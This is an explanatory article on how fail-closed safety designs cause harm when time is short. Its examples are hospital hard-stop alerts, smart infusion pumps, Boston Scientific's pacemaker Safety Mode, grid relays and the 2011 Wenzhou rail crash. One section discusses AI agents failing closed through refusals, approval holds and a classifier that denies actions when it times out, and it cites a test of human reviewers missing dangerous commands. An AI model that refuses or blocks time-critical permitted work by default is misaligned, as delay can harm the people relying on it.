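# When failing closed causes harm in time-critical AI deployments

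## What does failing closed mean, and when is stopping dangerous?

A system *fails closed* if a fault or doubt makes it block, stop or lock, and *fails open* if it lets the action or function continue. Engineers choose between these in advance for each kind of fault they can foresee. They pick the condition they expect to do the least harm, called the system's *safe state*. Stopping is a good choice for most machines. A stopped press can't crush anyone's hand, and a payment that a bank holds back today can go out tomorrow. But stopping is dangerous when people need the function within seconds or minutes, such as access to a drug, a way out of a building, or power for a ventilator.

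Electric door locks are a simple example of the choice. *Fail Safe vs. Fail Secure Electronic Locksets* (2020), a bulletin from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) on doors in research buildings, defines a "fail safe" lock as one that unlocks when it has no power and a "fail secure" lock as one that stays locked. In a power cut, a fail-secure lock protects a vault but traps people if it holds a fire exit shut. NIH wants fail-secure locks on doors to high-value or hazardous areas, such as biocontainment laboratories, provided that people can still get out. Often the outside of the door can stay locked while a push bar on the inside always releases the latch. This doesn't solve the problem for every door, because some high-security doors also lock on the exit side until someone scans a credential.

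Stairwells need their own rule because people who escape into one may find smoke there. According to iDigHardware's *Fail Safe vs Fail Secure* (2012), a trade page since updated, the 2024 International Building Code requires fail-safe electric locks on stairwell doors to unlock when the power fails, a fire alarm sounds or emergency staff send a signal. People can then leave the stairs and look for another exit.

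The words "safe" and "secure" are confusing outside the lock trade. In computing, *In my Wish List, an Automated Tool for Fail-Secure Design Analysis* (2014) defines a system as fail-safe if its safety requirements hold under faults, and fail-secure if its security requirements do. A power cut can leave a door meeting one set of requirements but not the other. "Open" and "closed" are clearer because they describe what the system does without implying that it was wise.

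A system in a safe state can also keep running. Failing in a known safe state helps prevent injury to people and destruction of property, according to a catalogue of security controls from NIST, the US standards agency, that STIGViewer reposts. Open Security Architecture's *SI-17 Fail-safe Procedures* reproduces the catalogue's entry on fail-safe procedures, which allows for doing nothing, restoring settings, restarting or calling designated staff, as well as shutting down. Many systems also have a *fallback mode*, a simpler way of operating that keeps some function going after a fault.

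### Interlocks and limits

An *interlock* prevents an action until set conditions hold. For example, a microwave oven will not run with its door open. Limits do the same for quantities. Hall, Shoemaker-Hunt and Hoffman (2020, in *Making Healthcare Safer III*) describe limits on "smart" infusion pumps, which feed drugs into a patient at a programmed rate and compare the dose with a stored library. A *soft limit* produces a warning that the nurse can acknowledge and pass. A *hard limit*, or hard stop, prevents the infusion until someone reprograms the pump. In electronic health records, some hard stops lift only after the clinician has consulted an expert such as a pharmacist (Feldman, Buchalter and Hayes, 2018, in *Health Information Technology in Healthcare Quality and Patient Safety*). This is an *escalation*, in which the decision passes to another person or authority and the work waits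 for the reply. An *override* is an authorised way for a person to proceed despite the block.

A soft limit may not stop the rare dangerous order, because clinicians often override warnings. *The Effect of Computerized Alerts on Prescribing and Patient Outcomes*, a systematic review, cites research in which they overrode between 49% and 96% of drug safety alerts. Many of those alerts were irrelevant, so a high override rate doesn't prove that clinicians were careless.

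The Therac-25, a computer-controlled radiotherapy machine made by Atomic Energy of Canada Limited (AECL), shows what can happen without a firm block. *An Investigation of the Therac-25 Accidents* (Leveson and Turner, 1993) describes how the earlier Therac-20 had mechanical interlocks and independent circuits to monitor the electron beam. For the Therac-25, AECL relied more on software and decided not to duplicate all of that hardware. Between June 1985 and January 1987, the machine gave six patients massive overdoses, causing deaths and serious injuries. The overdoses were partly caused by race conditions, errors that appear only when two software tasks use the same memory in an unlucky order. AECL's 1983 safety analysis had excluded programming errors and put the probability of the computer selecting the wrong energy at one in a hundred billion.

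The Therac-20's software had related faults, but they injured nobody because the machine still had hardware interlocks. Few accident histories come closer to a controlled experiment, though the two machines also differed in other ways. AECL recalled the Therac-25 in 1987 for changes that included hardware safeguards against software errors.

Three decades later, Leveson (2017) found in *The Therac-25* that designers were still replacing hardware interlocks with software. Leveson also restated a general design rule that it should be easy to reach a safe state and hard to take actions that can lead to an unsafe one. This rule is simple to apply to a radiation beam, because "off" is safe and the patient can usually have the session later. It is much less useful for systems that are dangerous to turn off.

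### False blocks and missed blocks

Any check can err by stopping an action that somebody needed (a *false block*) or by letting a harmful action through (a *missed block*). Making the check stricter usually reduces missed blocks but increases false ones.

*Reliability Considerations for the Operation of Large Accelerator User Facilities* (2016) gives the example of two sensors guarding one device in a particle accelerator. If the machine shuts down only when both sensors signal danger (a logical AND), false trips are rare, but one dead sensor can leave the device unprotected. If either sensor can trigger a shutdown (a logical OR), the device is well protected, but false trips multiply. According to the paper, "Perfect protection of a device implies many trips."

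The arithmetic is short. Let each sensor miss a real danger with probability *m* and raise a false alarm with probability *f*, independently of the others. Under AND, the pair misses with probability 2*m* − *m*² and trips falsely with probability *f*². Under OR the pattern reverses: *m*² for a miss and 2*f* − *f*² for a false trip. With both probabilities at 1%, the results are:

| Arrangement | Missed blocks, per real danger | False blocks, per harmless case |
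|---|---|---|
| One sensor | 1% | 1% |
| Two sensors, both must signal | 1.99% | 0.01% |
| Two sensors, either is enough | 0.01% | 1.99% |
| Three sensors, any two must signal | 0.03% | 0.03% |

Three sensors with a two-out-of-three vote do better than a single sensor in both columns, so the trade-off is not inevitable. It holds when designers move a threshold or change the voting rule without adding information. The gain from extra sensors depends on their failing independently, and a shared power supply or other shared component can undo it. Experience also adds information, so an operator can start with a low trip threshold on a new device and raise it once they know how the device behaves.

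Error rates can also mislead when harmful actions are rare. Suppose that one action in a thousand is harmful and that a check errs 1% of the time in each direction. Out of 100,000 actions, it will miss one harmful action and block 999 harmless ones. Whether the check is worth using depends on how much harm each kind of error does, and designers can easily overlook the harm from false blocks if they assume that stopping is always safe.

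### Dependable relays and secure relays

Power engineers have long had names for this pair of errors. A protective relay is meant to detect a fault on a line or generator and trip, ordering a circuit breaker to disconnect the equipment. The relay is *dependable* if it trips when it should, and *secure* if it trips only when it should. *The Risk of Hidden Failures to the United States Electrical Grid* (Barnes, Mate and Tabarez, 2021) attributes most hidden relay failures to a bias towards dependability.

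The terms "closed" and "secure" can be confusing. A relay that trips a breaker under uncertain conditions is failing closed, because the tripped breaker blocks the flow of power even though it is electrically open. "Secure" is used in opposite ways, since a "secure" relay keeps the power flowing and a "fail secure" lock keeps the door shut.

Directional comparison blocking, a common scheme, shows how the bias works. A relay sits at each end of a transmission line. When one detects a fault outside the line, it sends a signal that prevents the other from tripping. If no signal arrives, the other relay is free to trip. When the communications link is dead, the relays still protect the line against its own faults, but they can also disconnect it when the fault is elsewhere. A variant of the scheme sends a continuous tone instead, so that a broken link is detected immediately, without waiting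 for a fault.

Statistics on relay errors fit the bias. ReliabilityFirst's *2025 Misoperation Assessment* (2025), from one of the regional bodies that oversee grid reliability in North America, defines a misoperation as failing to operate, operating late, or operating when not required. The region's annual count fell from 277 in 2016 to 133 in 2024. Across the continent, unnecessary trips are by far the largest reported category, according to Oak Ridge National Laboratory's *NERC MISOPS* (2021). In the western region, all but two of the misoperations reported for early 2025 were unnecessary trips, according to WECC's *Indicator Dashboard Report Q2 2025*.

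An unnecessary trip is generally the milder error. WECC's *Indicator Dashboard Report Q4 2025* rates failed and slow trips during a fault as more severe because the fault stays on the system longer and remote equipment has to clear it. In one 2024 case that ReliabilityFirst describes, a relay failed to disconnect a generator during a fault, which could have damaged the generator. Favoring trips therefore makes sense for a single piece of equipment, but Oak Ridge also quotes the finding that misoperations have worsened most cascading outages.

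### Denial, delay and the time budget

A block can result in a *denial*, where the system refuses the action and it never happens, or a *delay*, where the action happens late, after a check, an answer or a restart. Designers tend to treat delay as less harmful, and it often is.

How dangerous it is to stop depends on how fast harm grows while nothing is done. This speed, rather than the importance of the decision, makes a situation time-critical. A wrongly blocked pension payment may do a lot of damage, but there are usually days to correct it. Sepsis, the body's life-threatening reaction to an infection, leaves far less time. Feldman and colleagues give one hour as the target for starting antibiotics and intravenous fluids.

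The *time budget* is how long a decision can wait before waiting does more harm than the check prevents. If *H*(*t*) is the harm that builds up over a wait of length *t*, and *B* is the harm the check is expected to prevent (the probability that it catches a mistake times the damage the mistake would do), the budget runs out when *H*(*t*) reaches *B*. For a vault door in a power cut, *H* stays close to zero for hours. For a fire exit, it may be small for the first minute and then climb steeply. A ten-minute call to a pharmacist uses a sixth of the sepsis hour, which may be worth it if the dose looks wrong. If nobody answers, the delay has the same effect as a refusal, even though nobody refused the dose.

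### Where an AI agent can fail closed

An AI agent is a language model that acts through software tools, for example by running commands or changing records. It can fail closed at several points. The model may refuse the request. An approval step may hold the action until a person answers. The system may block the action because a safety filter is unavailable or its check times out. The agent may also stop and hand control back.

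Most of these appear in the documentation of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent. *Permission modes* explains that in manual mode, the agent asks the user before most file edits and shell commands. In auto mode, a second model, the classifier, reviews actions instead. When this review runs on Anthropic's servers and produces no verdict, for instance because it timed out, Claude Code denies the action. After three blocks in a row, or twenty in a session, it goes back to asking the user. In automated runs with no user to ask, Claude Code skips the action and continues with the rest of its work.

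Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* acknowledges that the classifier may allow some risky actions and occasionally block benign ones. Denial is a reasonable default for programming, since most code can wait. An agent handling urgent drug orders would need to give more weight to the harm caused by delay.

### Five ways a block does harm

The damage from failing closed takes five main forms, and a single incident can combine several of them.

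- **The rule does not fit the case.** The block works as designed, but the designers did not foresee this patient or this emergency. *The Effect of Computerized Alerts on Prescribing and Patient Outcomes* mentions a hospital alert, close to a hard stop, that caused clinically important delays to treatment.
- **A sensor or signal is wrong.** The rule may be sound, but it acts on false information or on none. The relay that disconnects a healthy line because its communications link has failed belongs here.
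- **The fallback mode is too weak.** Something keeps working after the fault, but too little to meet the need. Emergency lighting helps people to leave a hospital; it does nothing for an operation already under way.
- **Many sensible local stops add up to a system failure.** Each device protects its own equipment and has no information about the rest. Barnes and colleagues recount a 1995 event in southern Idaho in which a relay wrongly tripped one line because of a fault on a parallel line. A third line then overloaded and tripped, correctly on its own terms, and the grid had to shed several gigawatts of demand.
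- **The people who could release the block are overloaded.** One disturbance can stop many units at once, as when a whole fleet of trains shuts down and each train needs a technician to restart it. Requests then queue, and delays lengthen just when the time budget is shortest.

Overload can also produce the opposite error, because tired reviewers start to approve everything. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes a test in which 1,053 paid testers each met one clearly dangerous command among ordinary approval requests. The testers caught 13.6% of these commands, while the classifier caught 89%. The testers' rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after fifty or more requests. They were not working on their own projects, which may have made them less careful, and Anthropic was testing its own product. Because every planted command was dangerous,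 the test measured missed blocks but not false ones.

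## What happened when hospital software, pumps and pacemakers held back treatment?

Warfarin prevents blood clots, but patients who take it with the antibiotic trimethoprim-sulfamethoxazole are much more likely to bleed. Hospital ordering software usually warns clinicians about the combination, but they often override the warning. In 2006, researchers in Philadelphia tried a block that was harder to override. The block changed what clinicians ordered, but the trial ended early because four patients received a needed drug too late.

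### The Philadelphia trial

*Unintended effects of a computerized physician order entry nearly hard-stop alert* (Strom, Schinnar and Aberra, 2010) reports a trial that randomised 1,981 clinicians at two academic medical centres. One group got a "nearly hard stop" when they tried to order both drugs for the same patient. According to Penn Medicine, the University of Pennsylvania's health system, the software blocked the order unless the clinician certified, by a deliberately inconvenient method, that the patient needed both. In the control group, a pharmacist intervened, as was usual practice.

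The trial ran from 9 August 2006 to 13 February 2007. Clinicians wrote 8,826 prescriptions for one drug or the other, and 342 set off an alert. A response counted as desired if the clinician did not reorder the drug within ten minutes. Clinicians gave the desired response to 111 of 194 alerts (57.2%) in the near-hard-stop group and 20 of 148 (13.5%) in the control group. The near-hard-stop group would have had about 26 desired responses at the control group's rate, so the block added about 85.

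The university's Institutional Review Board, which oversees research on patients, then ended the trial. Two patients in the near-hard-stop group had waited for the antibiotic and two for warfarin. The board had at first rejected the study because it thought the block would so obviously work that leaving a control group without it would be unethical.

According to *The Effect of Computerized Alerts on Prescribing and Patient Outcomes*, the alert either delayed an antibiotic that the patient needed or led to "inadvertent warfarin discontinuation". In the warfarin cases, the block seems to have interrupted treatment already under way.

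### Were the four patients harmed?

Strom and colleagues call the delays "clinically important" and write that all four patients needed the drug immediately. Penn Medicine states that none of them came to harm. Both accounts can be true, because a delay raises the risk of harm without always causing it. Someone who misses a few doses of warfarin is more likely to have a clot, but will probably not have one that week.

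The fact that four patients escaped injury is weak evidence that such delays are safe. Even if each delay had a 50% chance of injuring the patient, all four would escape about one time in sixteen. The board's job was to prevent injuries, so it had to decide based on patients' exposure to the delays rather than wait for someone to be hurt.

The benefit is just as hard to measure, because the trial's main result concerns what clinicians ordered, not how many bleeds the block prevented. In the near-hard-stop group, about one treatment was delayed for every 49 alerts, or for every 21 extra desired responses. Whether the benefit outweighs the harm depends on how many of those 21 patients would have bled without the block.

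The outcome measure also can't distinguish false blocks from correct ones, a recurring flaw in research on blocks. If a patient needed the antibiotic and the clinician gave up on the order, the trial would have counted that as a desired response. The researchers found the four delays only because they also monitored patients for unintended consequences.

Afterwards, both hospitals relied on a pharmacist to call whenever a clinician ordered the two drugs together. About 300 patients a year still received both, sometimes for good reason, as with some HIV patients. Unlike the software, a pharmacist can listen to the clinician's reason. But the control group had also had a pharmacist, and its clinicians changed course after fewer than one alert in seven. The hospitals had accepted that more unsafe orders would go through so that fewer justified ones would be blocked.

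### What reviews of alerts have found

Powers and colleagues (2018) reviewed the wider research on hard stops. TechTarget reported their conclusion that hard stops have an important role, but that more research is needed to establish when to use them. Two of the studies reported that clinicians accepted their hard stops well, and one attributed this to how rarely the stops appeared. Powers and colleagues also warned that hard stops must be carefully assessed for possible harms, and that designers who skip testing with users are more likely to cause unintended consequences.

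Their advice fits the Philadelphia trial, where the drug interaction was real and the alert was fairly rare, at about one in 26 prescriptions. Even so, the block affected patients whose needs its designers had not planned for.

Research on alerts of all kinds has measured prescribing much more often than patient outcomes. *The Effect of Computerized Alerts on Prescribing and Patient Outcomes* covers 69 studies, of which 58 found better prescribing. Only 11 reported patient outcomes. Seven of these found a benefit and two found no significant effect. Of the other two, one was the Philadelphia trial and one found a rise in surgical infections, which its researchers considered within acceptable limits. Most of the 69 studies did not meet the review's quality criteria. All four studies of passive alerts, which need no response from the clinician, also found better prescribing. Four studies are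 too few to rank the designs, but they are a reason to try a passive alert before a block.

### How a smart pump checks a dose

Ordering software acts before a drug reaches the ward. A smart infusion pump acts at the bedside, often on drugs that work within minutes, so the time budget is shorter. Kuitunen, Kärkkäinen and colleagues (2022), in *Dose error reduction software in medication safety risk management*, describe how a neonatal intensive care unit in Helsinki prepared its pumps. In outline, the check works like this:

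1. Staff build a drug library that lists each drug's standard concentrations and dose limits, and load it onto the pumps.
2. The nurse selects the drug and its concentration on the pump and enters the patient's weight.
3. The nurse enters the infusion rate in millilitres per hour.
4. The pump converts the rate into a dose for the patient's weight and compares it with the limits.
5. If the dose is within the limits, the infusion can start. If not, the pump warns the nurse (soft limit) or refuses the dose (hard limit).

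The conversion in the fourth step is

dose per kg per hour = (rate × concentration) ÷ weight.

For example, a 3.5 kg baby might be prescribed the painkiller fentanyl at 2 micrograms per kg per hour, from a syringe containing 5 micrograms per ml. The correct rate is 1.4 ml per hour. If the nurse types 14 by mistake, the pump calculates a dose of 20 micrograms per kg per hour, which is above the unit's limit of 2.2, and gives a warning.

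The Helsinki team set each limit at 1.1 times the highest usual dose, which left room for rounding, and tested the limits with simulated errors. None of the 32 correct doses produced a warning. The pumps caught all 32 tenfold errors, but only 70 of the 96 twofold, fivefold and tenfold errors combined (73%). When the researchers swapped the rates of two drugs, the pumps caught only 24 of 98 errors. Many of the errors produced a dose that would have been normal for another baby. Doubling a low fentanyl dose of 0.5 micrograms, for example, gives 1.0, which is well within the limit. A tighter limit would catch this error but also stop correct doses for babies who need more.

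The team used only soft limits, because patients in intensive care may occasionally need more than the usual maximum. This is the main argument against a hard limit on such drugs, since a library's range is meant for typical patients and the sickest patients are the least typical.

The check also depends on what the nurse enters. England's Health Services Safety Investigations Body investigated three incidents in which staff had set the wrong concentration of fentanyl (*Procurement, usability and adoption of 'smart' infusion pumps*, 2021). In one, a doctor wanted to give 25 micrograms and the pump delivered about 600. The limits did not prevent this because the pump was calculating with the wrong concentration. A wrong entry can also cause the pump to block a correct dose. If a nurse enters half the patient's true weight and then the correct rate, the pump calculates double the true dose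 per kilogram and may refuse it.

### What hard limits stopped

The best argument for hard limits is that they block doses too large for any patient to need. *Smart pumps improve medication safety but increase alert burden in neonatal care* (Melton, Timmons and colleagues, 2019) covers more than 370,000 infusion starts in a neonatal unit in Cincinnati. Over three years, hard limits stopped 160 attempts to exceed the maximum dose, some at up to 29 times that dose, an overdose that could kill a newborn.

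The researchers then reviewed 20 of the hard stops by hand. Fifteen were true discrepancies. The other five appeared to come from nurses priming the pump, which means filling its tubing with the drug before treatment. Nurses had programmed two to four times the dose to finish priming in 15 to 30 minutes instead of an hour, and told the researchers they did this because of urgent patient needs. In those cases the limit slowed the preparation of a treatment but did not stop a dose to the patient. With only 20 cases reviewed, the true share of hard stops caused by priming could be anywhere from about a tenth to a half.

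Dose limits are harder to set for vasopressors, which treat the dangerously low blood pressure of shock by narrowing the blood vessels. Doctors adjust the dose to the patient's response, so a high dose may be a typing error or a deliberate attempt to save a patient who is getting worse. *Optimization of intelligent infusion pump technology to minimize vasopressor pump programming errors* (Vadiei, Shuman and colleagues, 2017) compared 65,680 vasopressor entries from five hospitals in one network, before and after the network added hard upper limits.

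| | Before hard limits | After hard limits |
|---|---|---|
| Vasopressor entries | 19,377 | 46,303 |
| Alert rate | 4.7% | 4.0% |
| Effective alerts, as a share of alerts | 23.0% | 37.3% |
| Average dose increase beyond the soft limit | 188% | 95% |

A hard limit almost guarantees a higher share of effective alerts, since the nurse can no longer continue past it. Vadiei and colleagues treat that higher share as more errors prevented. They may well be right about most of the alerts, and the fall in the size of the excess doses is encouraging. But to count the errors prevented, researchers would need to know which doses the doctors had intended. The study also had no randomised control group, so other changes at the hospitals could have contributed to the results.

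*Monitoring smart infusion pumps in adult intensive care units* (Narváez-Martínez, Rosas-Santana and colleagues, 2026) covers 35,738 infusions given in 2023 at a hospital in Bogotá, where the pumps recorded 5,589 hard-limit blocks. The researchers describe these blocks as preventing harm to patients. For noradrenaline, a vasopressor, the limit was 0.8 micrograms per kg per minute, and the pumps blocked entries ranging from 0.9 to 280. An entry of 280 is surely a mistake, but 0.9 is only an eighth above the limit and could be either a slip or a doctor's considered decision for a patient in severe shock.

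Bogotá had more than two hundred times as many hard-limit blocks per infusion as Cincinnati. Its nurses are unlikely to have made two hundred times as many dangerous errors. The hospitals treat different patients, their pumps may count attempts differently, and Bogotá was in its first year with the monitoring system. Limits set closer to normal practice would also raise the count, and some of the resulting blocks would be false.

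### Why a blocked dose rarely becomes a case

None of this research describes a patient who was injured because a pump refused a dose, though it could happen. For example, doctors sometimes treat poisoning by certain heart drugs with insulin at ten or more times the rate they would use for diabetes, and a hard limit meant for diabetes would block that rate. The published record on pumps is thin, partly because of what hospitals and researchers count.

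| Source of data | What it counts | How a false block would appear |
|---|---|---|
| Strom and colleagues | Orders that the clinician did not repeat within ten minutes | As a desired response |
| Vadiei and colleagues | Effective alerts | Probably as an effective alert |
| Narváez-Martínez and colleagues | Hard-limit blocks | As harm prevented |
| Melton and colleagues, reviewed sample | Hard stops, with a likely cause for each | As a separate category |

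Only the last approach can find false blocks, and it requires someone to review each case. Pump logs record the drug, dose and time, but a nurse's reason for exceeding a limit is usually in the notes or unrecorded. HSSIB found that hospitals often don't inspect the logs unless a patient has been harmed. It called this a missed opportunity and recommended a common format for sharing log data. It also judged the evidence too weak to establish whether smart pumps reduce medication errors, so the benefits of the limits are also uncertain.

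An overdose is also easier to notice than a blocked dose. In the English incidents, staff found an empty syringe, in two cases after an alarm. If a dose is blocked, the syringe stays full, and if the patient then gets worse, the illness is the obvious explanation, particularly in intensive care, where many patients would have got worse anyway. Staff may also get around the block, for example by restarting the infusion in the pump's basic mode, which has no dose limits. The patient then gets the drug a few minutes late, and the record shows a cancelled infusion followed by an ordinary one.

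These gaps bias the comparison in favour of blocking. Hospitals can count the overdoses that hard limits stop because each one leaves a record, but they learn of a harmful delay only if somebody suspects the block and reports it. Nobody has measured these hidden injuries, so we can't conclude that they are common. A hospital could start by asking for a reason whenever a nurse hits a hard limit, and by having a pharmacist review a sample each month.

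### The Accolade pacemaker's Safety Mode

Harm from blocked treatment is easier to count in implanted devices, because the device reports its own state and doctors usually have to operate. A pacemaker sends small electrical pulses that make the heart beat when its own rhythm is too slow. Boston Scientific's Accolade pacemakers have a Safety Mode that is meant to maintain basic pacing after repeated faults.

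The fault in this case begins in the battery. Boston Scientific (2024) traced it to an unexpected concentration of lithium salts, which came from variation in how workers assembled the batteries. This can raise the battery's impedance, which here acts as an internal resistance. The voltage that reaches the electronics is roughly

*V* = *E* − *I* × *R*,

where *E* is the battery's voltage at rest, *I* the current and *R* the internal resistance. Radio communication with a clinic's programmer or a home monitor needs more power than anything else the pacemaker does. If *R* is high, the extra current can pull *V* below the minimum, and the device resets. Three resets within 48 hours put it into Safety Mode.

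The switch to Safety Mode is quick. In Ingenio, an earlier Boston Scientific pacemaker family with a similar battery problem, pacing resumed within one second of a reset and continued without delay in Safety Mode, according to a notice hosted by CSANZ, the heart specialists' society of Australia and New Zealand. Safety Mode causes trouble because its settings are the same for every patient and doctors cannot change them.

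| Function | Setting in Safety Mode | What can go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Chambers paced | Lower chambers only | The upper and lower chambers lose their coordination |
| Rate | 72.5 pulses a minute | The rate does not adapt to exercise |
| Pulse | 5 volts for 1 millisecond | The pulse can stimulate nearby muscles and drains the battery faster |
| Sensing | 0.25 millivolts, between the lead and the pacemaker's case | The device can pick up signals from other muscles |

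The sensing is the most dangerous of these. A pacemaker normally holds back its pulse when it detects a natural heartbeat, to avoid interfering with it. In Safety Mode, which is meant to prevent harm, the device senses across a wide stretch of the body at high sensitivity, so it can mistake chest muscle activity for a heartbeat and wrongly withhold the pulse. A patient with a reasonable rhythm of their own may not notice, but one who depends on pacing may have no heartbeat until the muscle activity stops.

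### Why doctors cannot switch it off

The US Food and Drug Administration's *Pacemaker Recall* states that a device cannot leave Safety Mode and that doctors must replace it. The FDA gives no engineering reason, but a plausible one is that three resets suggest the main system has become unreliable, and a device that returned to it could reset again while the patient was alone. That reasoning is good for an unknown fault but weaker here, because pausing the radio would have removed the cause of most of the resets while the pacemaker kept its normal settings.

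Because the pacemaker is locked in Safety Mode, the patient needs an operation to replace it, which carries its own risks. In Safety Mode, the pacemaker's metal case is part of the electrical circuit, so pacing fails when the surgeon lifts the case out of the body. The electrical tool that surgeons use to seal blood vessels can also stop the pacing. A pacemaker near the end of its battery life normally has three months of power in reserve, but Boston Scientific warns that one in Safety Mode may have less, so the operation may be urgent.

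About 70% of the early Safety Mode events happened during clinic check-ups, when the programmer's radio session triggered them. An event there is safer than one at home because staff are present. For at-risk patients who still had an affected device, Boston Scientific suggested that clinics consider doing the check with the patient lying down and resuscitation equipment nearby. It advised against giving up remote monitoring, even though the radio could trigger the fault. Without the radio, a patient at home could be in Safety Mode and nobody would know until the next visit, according to FDA's *Accolade Pacemaker Devices by Boston Scientific* (2024).

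### How many patients it harmed

Boston Scientific's *Urgent Field Safety Notice* (2025) reports 1,360 Safety Mode events from the battery fault, out of about 1.8 million devices distributed worldwide. This is under 0.1%, but most devices were still young, and the fault appears when the battery has about four years or less left. The company put the lifetime rate at 3.27% for the worst-affected models. The Heart Rhythm Society, a professional body, gives an occurrence rate for the Ingenio family of 8% at nine years and 49% at eleven.

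Safety Mode most often led to early replacement of the pacemaker. But Boston Scientific cites research by Caughron and colleagues in which 52% of patients who depended on pacing or were otherwise at risk had a major complication, such as fainting, a fall, a pause in the heartbeat or death. By September 2025, the company knew of two deaths, both in patients who depended on pacing and whose pacemakers had entered Safety Mode outside a clinic.

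Other manufacturers' fallback modes seem to have done better. In *Safety of a pacemaker mode intended to protect patients*, Bahbah, Hauser and colleagues (2025) searched FDA's database of device reports for 2014 to 2024. They found 648 major events in three companies' fallback modes: 537 in Boston Scientific's Safety Mode, 80 in Abbott's equivalent and 31 in Medtronic's. A battery fault was pushing Boston Scientific's devices into Safety Mode, so these totals do not show which mode is safest. It is fairer to compare what happened once devices were in the mode. Of 354 reports of fainting in Safety Mode, 204 described withheld pulses or false sensing, while none of the 71 fainting reports for the other two companies' modes did. These voluntary and company reports suggest that a device can have a fallback mode without this weakness.

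FDA's *Pacemaker Correction* lists four deaths and 2,557 serious injuries as of 18 March 2026, up from two deaths and 832 injuries in the agency's first recall notice. Many of the 2,557 may be operations on patients who never fainted, as early pacemaker replacement was the most common outcome. The US federal reporting rule for device importers, in the eCFR, defines a serious injury as one that is life-threatening, causes permanent impairment or damage, or requires intervention to prevent permanent impairment. Replacement surgery could fall under the last part of that definition.

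The March 2026 count of injuries is also nearly twice the number of Safety Mode events that Boston Scientific had reported six months before. Some of the difference may be new events, and some may be pacemakers that doctors replaced because of a battery warning. The FDA does not break the figure down. An unnecessary operation is a real injury, and leaving it out would understate the harm the block caused. But counting such operations together with cardiac arrests makes it hard to judge how dangerous Safety Mode is.

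### How the first fix caused new faults

In August 2025, Boston Scientific released a software update, SMR5, that makes the pacemaker test its battery once a day with a radio burst lasting milliseconds. If the battery's impedance is raised, the pacemaker issues an alert. If the impedance gets worse, the pacemaker turns off its wireless link before repeated resets can trigger Safety Mode. The patient loses remote monitoring but keeps normal pacing, which is more important.

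Within weeks, the company found two faults in the update. The update turned off the main radio sessions but left the automatic low-power wake-ups running, and these could still put a device with a weak battery into Safety Mode, though less often. It also introduced a new false alarm. When a magnet was near the patient, the test could misread a healthy device's battery and turn off the wireless link, which stopped remote monitoring unnecessarily. Clinics could still communicate with the device by holding a wand over it. FDA lists a third possible fault, a battery reading that gets stuck, which had not occurred in any patient.

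Boston Scientific still advised clinics to install SMR5, which seems right because pacing was unaffected and the alternative for patients at risk was surgery. A second update, SMR6, released in March 2026, corrected the faults. Cardiovascular Business' *Boston Scientific pacemakers recalled again* reports that that recall covered more than 1.4 million devices.

Even then, Boston Scientific estimated in its *Urgent Medical Device Correction* (2026) that 7.6% of devices in the larger-battery models would need early replacement because the test would turn off their wireless link. These devices would lose an average of about 11% of their expected life. The FDA adds that the battery alert may flag devices that were never at risk of entering Safety Mode at home. Some pacing-dependent patients also still faced a small risk that their device would enter Safety Mode during check-ups with the wand.

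The new software also changed how clinics learn that a weak battery has turned off a monitored patient's wireless link. The earlier software would have generated an alert. Now the patient appears on a "Patient Not Monitored" page after 14 days, so the clinic has to check that page. Two weeks is probably acceptable while pacing is normal.

### Two other device faults

Some pacemakers have a "safety switch" that can act on a single reading, rather than on a repeated signal such as three resets in 48 hours. The device measures the impedance of each lead, the wire that runs to the heart, and changes how it uses the lead if the value is too high, which is sensible if the wire has broken. *High‐impedance alerts with pulse generator—Lead mismatch* describes 19 patients in whom the switch operated on 21 leads after transient, unexplained high readings. Every other measurement on those leads was normal.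 All 21 cases occurred among 641 pairings of a pacemaker with a lead that did not match it, and none among 241 matched pairings.

Requiring a second high reading might have avoided these switches, but it would also have briefly delayed the switch when a wire really had broken. The switches happened a median of about 12 months after implantation, while clinics first recorded an abnormality at a median of about 19 months. The clinic did not routinely monitor pacemakers remotely, so some patients probably lived with the changed setting for months before anyone noticed.

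The other fault involves a controller for the Impella, a small pump that supports a failing heart. *FDA Issues Early Alert on Abiomed Heart Pump Controller Quality Issues* (2026) reports that some controllers may fail to recognise a cassette they need during setup, or may not start up. Either problem could delay treatment for a patient whose heart cannot pump enough blood. The manufacturer, Abiomed, had reported no deaths or serious injuries by 8 September 2026. It asked customers to remove the affected controllers from use, but FDA said hospitals could keep using the ones they had until Abiomed serviced them. Withdrawing them all at once to avoid a fault that might affect a few patients would have denied treatment to every patient who needed one.

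## What happened when safety systems stopped trains or delayed an aircraft's braking?

An infusion pump that blocks a dose usually affects one patient, but a safety system that stops a train affects hundreds of people, possibly leaving them beside a fire or in front of another train. Railways still stop trains when in doubt, because a stationary train on open track with red signals behind it is very safe. In four accidents between 1993 and 2011, a safety system stopped a train or delayed an aircraft's braking at a dangerous moment. All four accidents had several causes, and the safety system's action was not always the most important.

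### Wenzhou, 2011

Automatic train protection (ATP) brakes a train if the signalling does not allow it to continue. The signalling in turn depends on track circuits, which use an electric current in the rails to detect whether a train is on each section of track. On 23 July 2011, lightning damaged this equipment near Wenzhou, in eastern China. Railway Gazette gives the sequence of events from the official report:

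1. A fuse failed in a trackside signal assembly, which then showed its section of track as clear even with a train on it.
2. A station technician noticed three other faulty signals but missed this one.
3. The dispatcher, who was handling at least ten trains in the storm, told the driver of train D3115 to proceed with caution, and to drive by sight at under 20 km/h after any red light.
4. The faulty signalling stopped D3115. The driver tried to override the ATP but could not reach the dispatcher by radio.
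5. The dispatcher's screen showed the track as clear, so the dispatcher sent on the next train, D301.
6. After more than seven minutes, D3115 got moving. It entered a section with a working track circuit and reappeared on the screen.
7. Staff tried to radio D301's driver. Less than a minute later, D301 ran into the back of D3115.

D301 was travelling at 99 km/h. Four coaches fell off a viaduct, and 40 people died.

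The lightning had made the ATP fail closed, stopping a train that could have continued slowly, and the detection equipment fail open, showing occupied track as empty. Railways can stop trains freely only because they expect the detection equipment to protect a stopped train from trains behind it.

The official inquiry blamed serious design flaws in the signalling and train control equipment, poor management, and the mishandling of the lightning strike. It held 54 people responsible, including a former railway minister. It also found that the ministry had allowed the signal equipment to be installed before it had been tested enough.

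The stop exposed D3115 to the collision but was not the only cause. If detection had worked, the stop would only have delayed the passengers by seven minutes. But if the train had kept moving, even at 20 km/h, it could have covered more than 2 km in that time and would probably have reached the next track circuit early enough for the dispatcher to hold D301.

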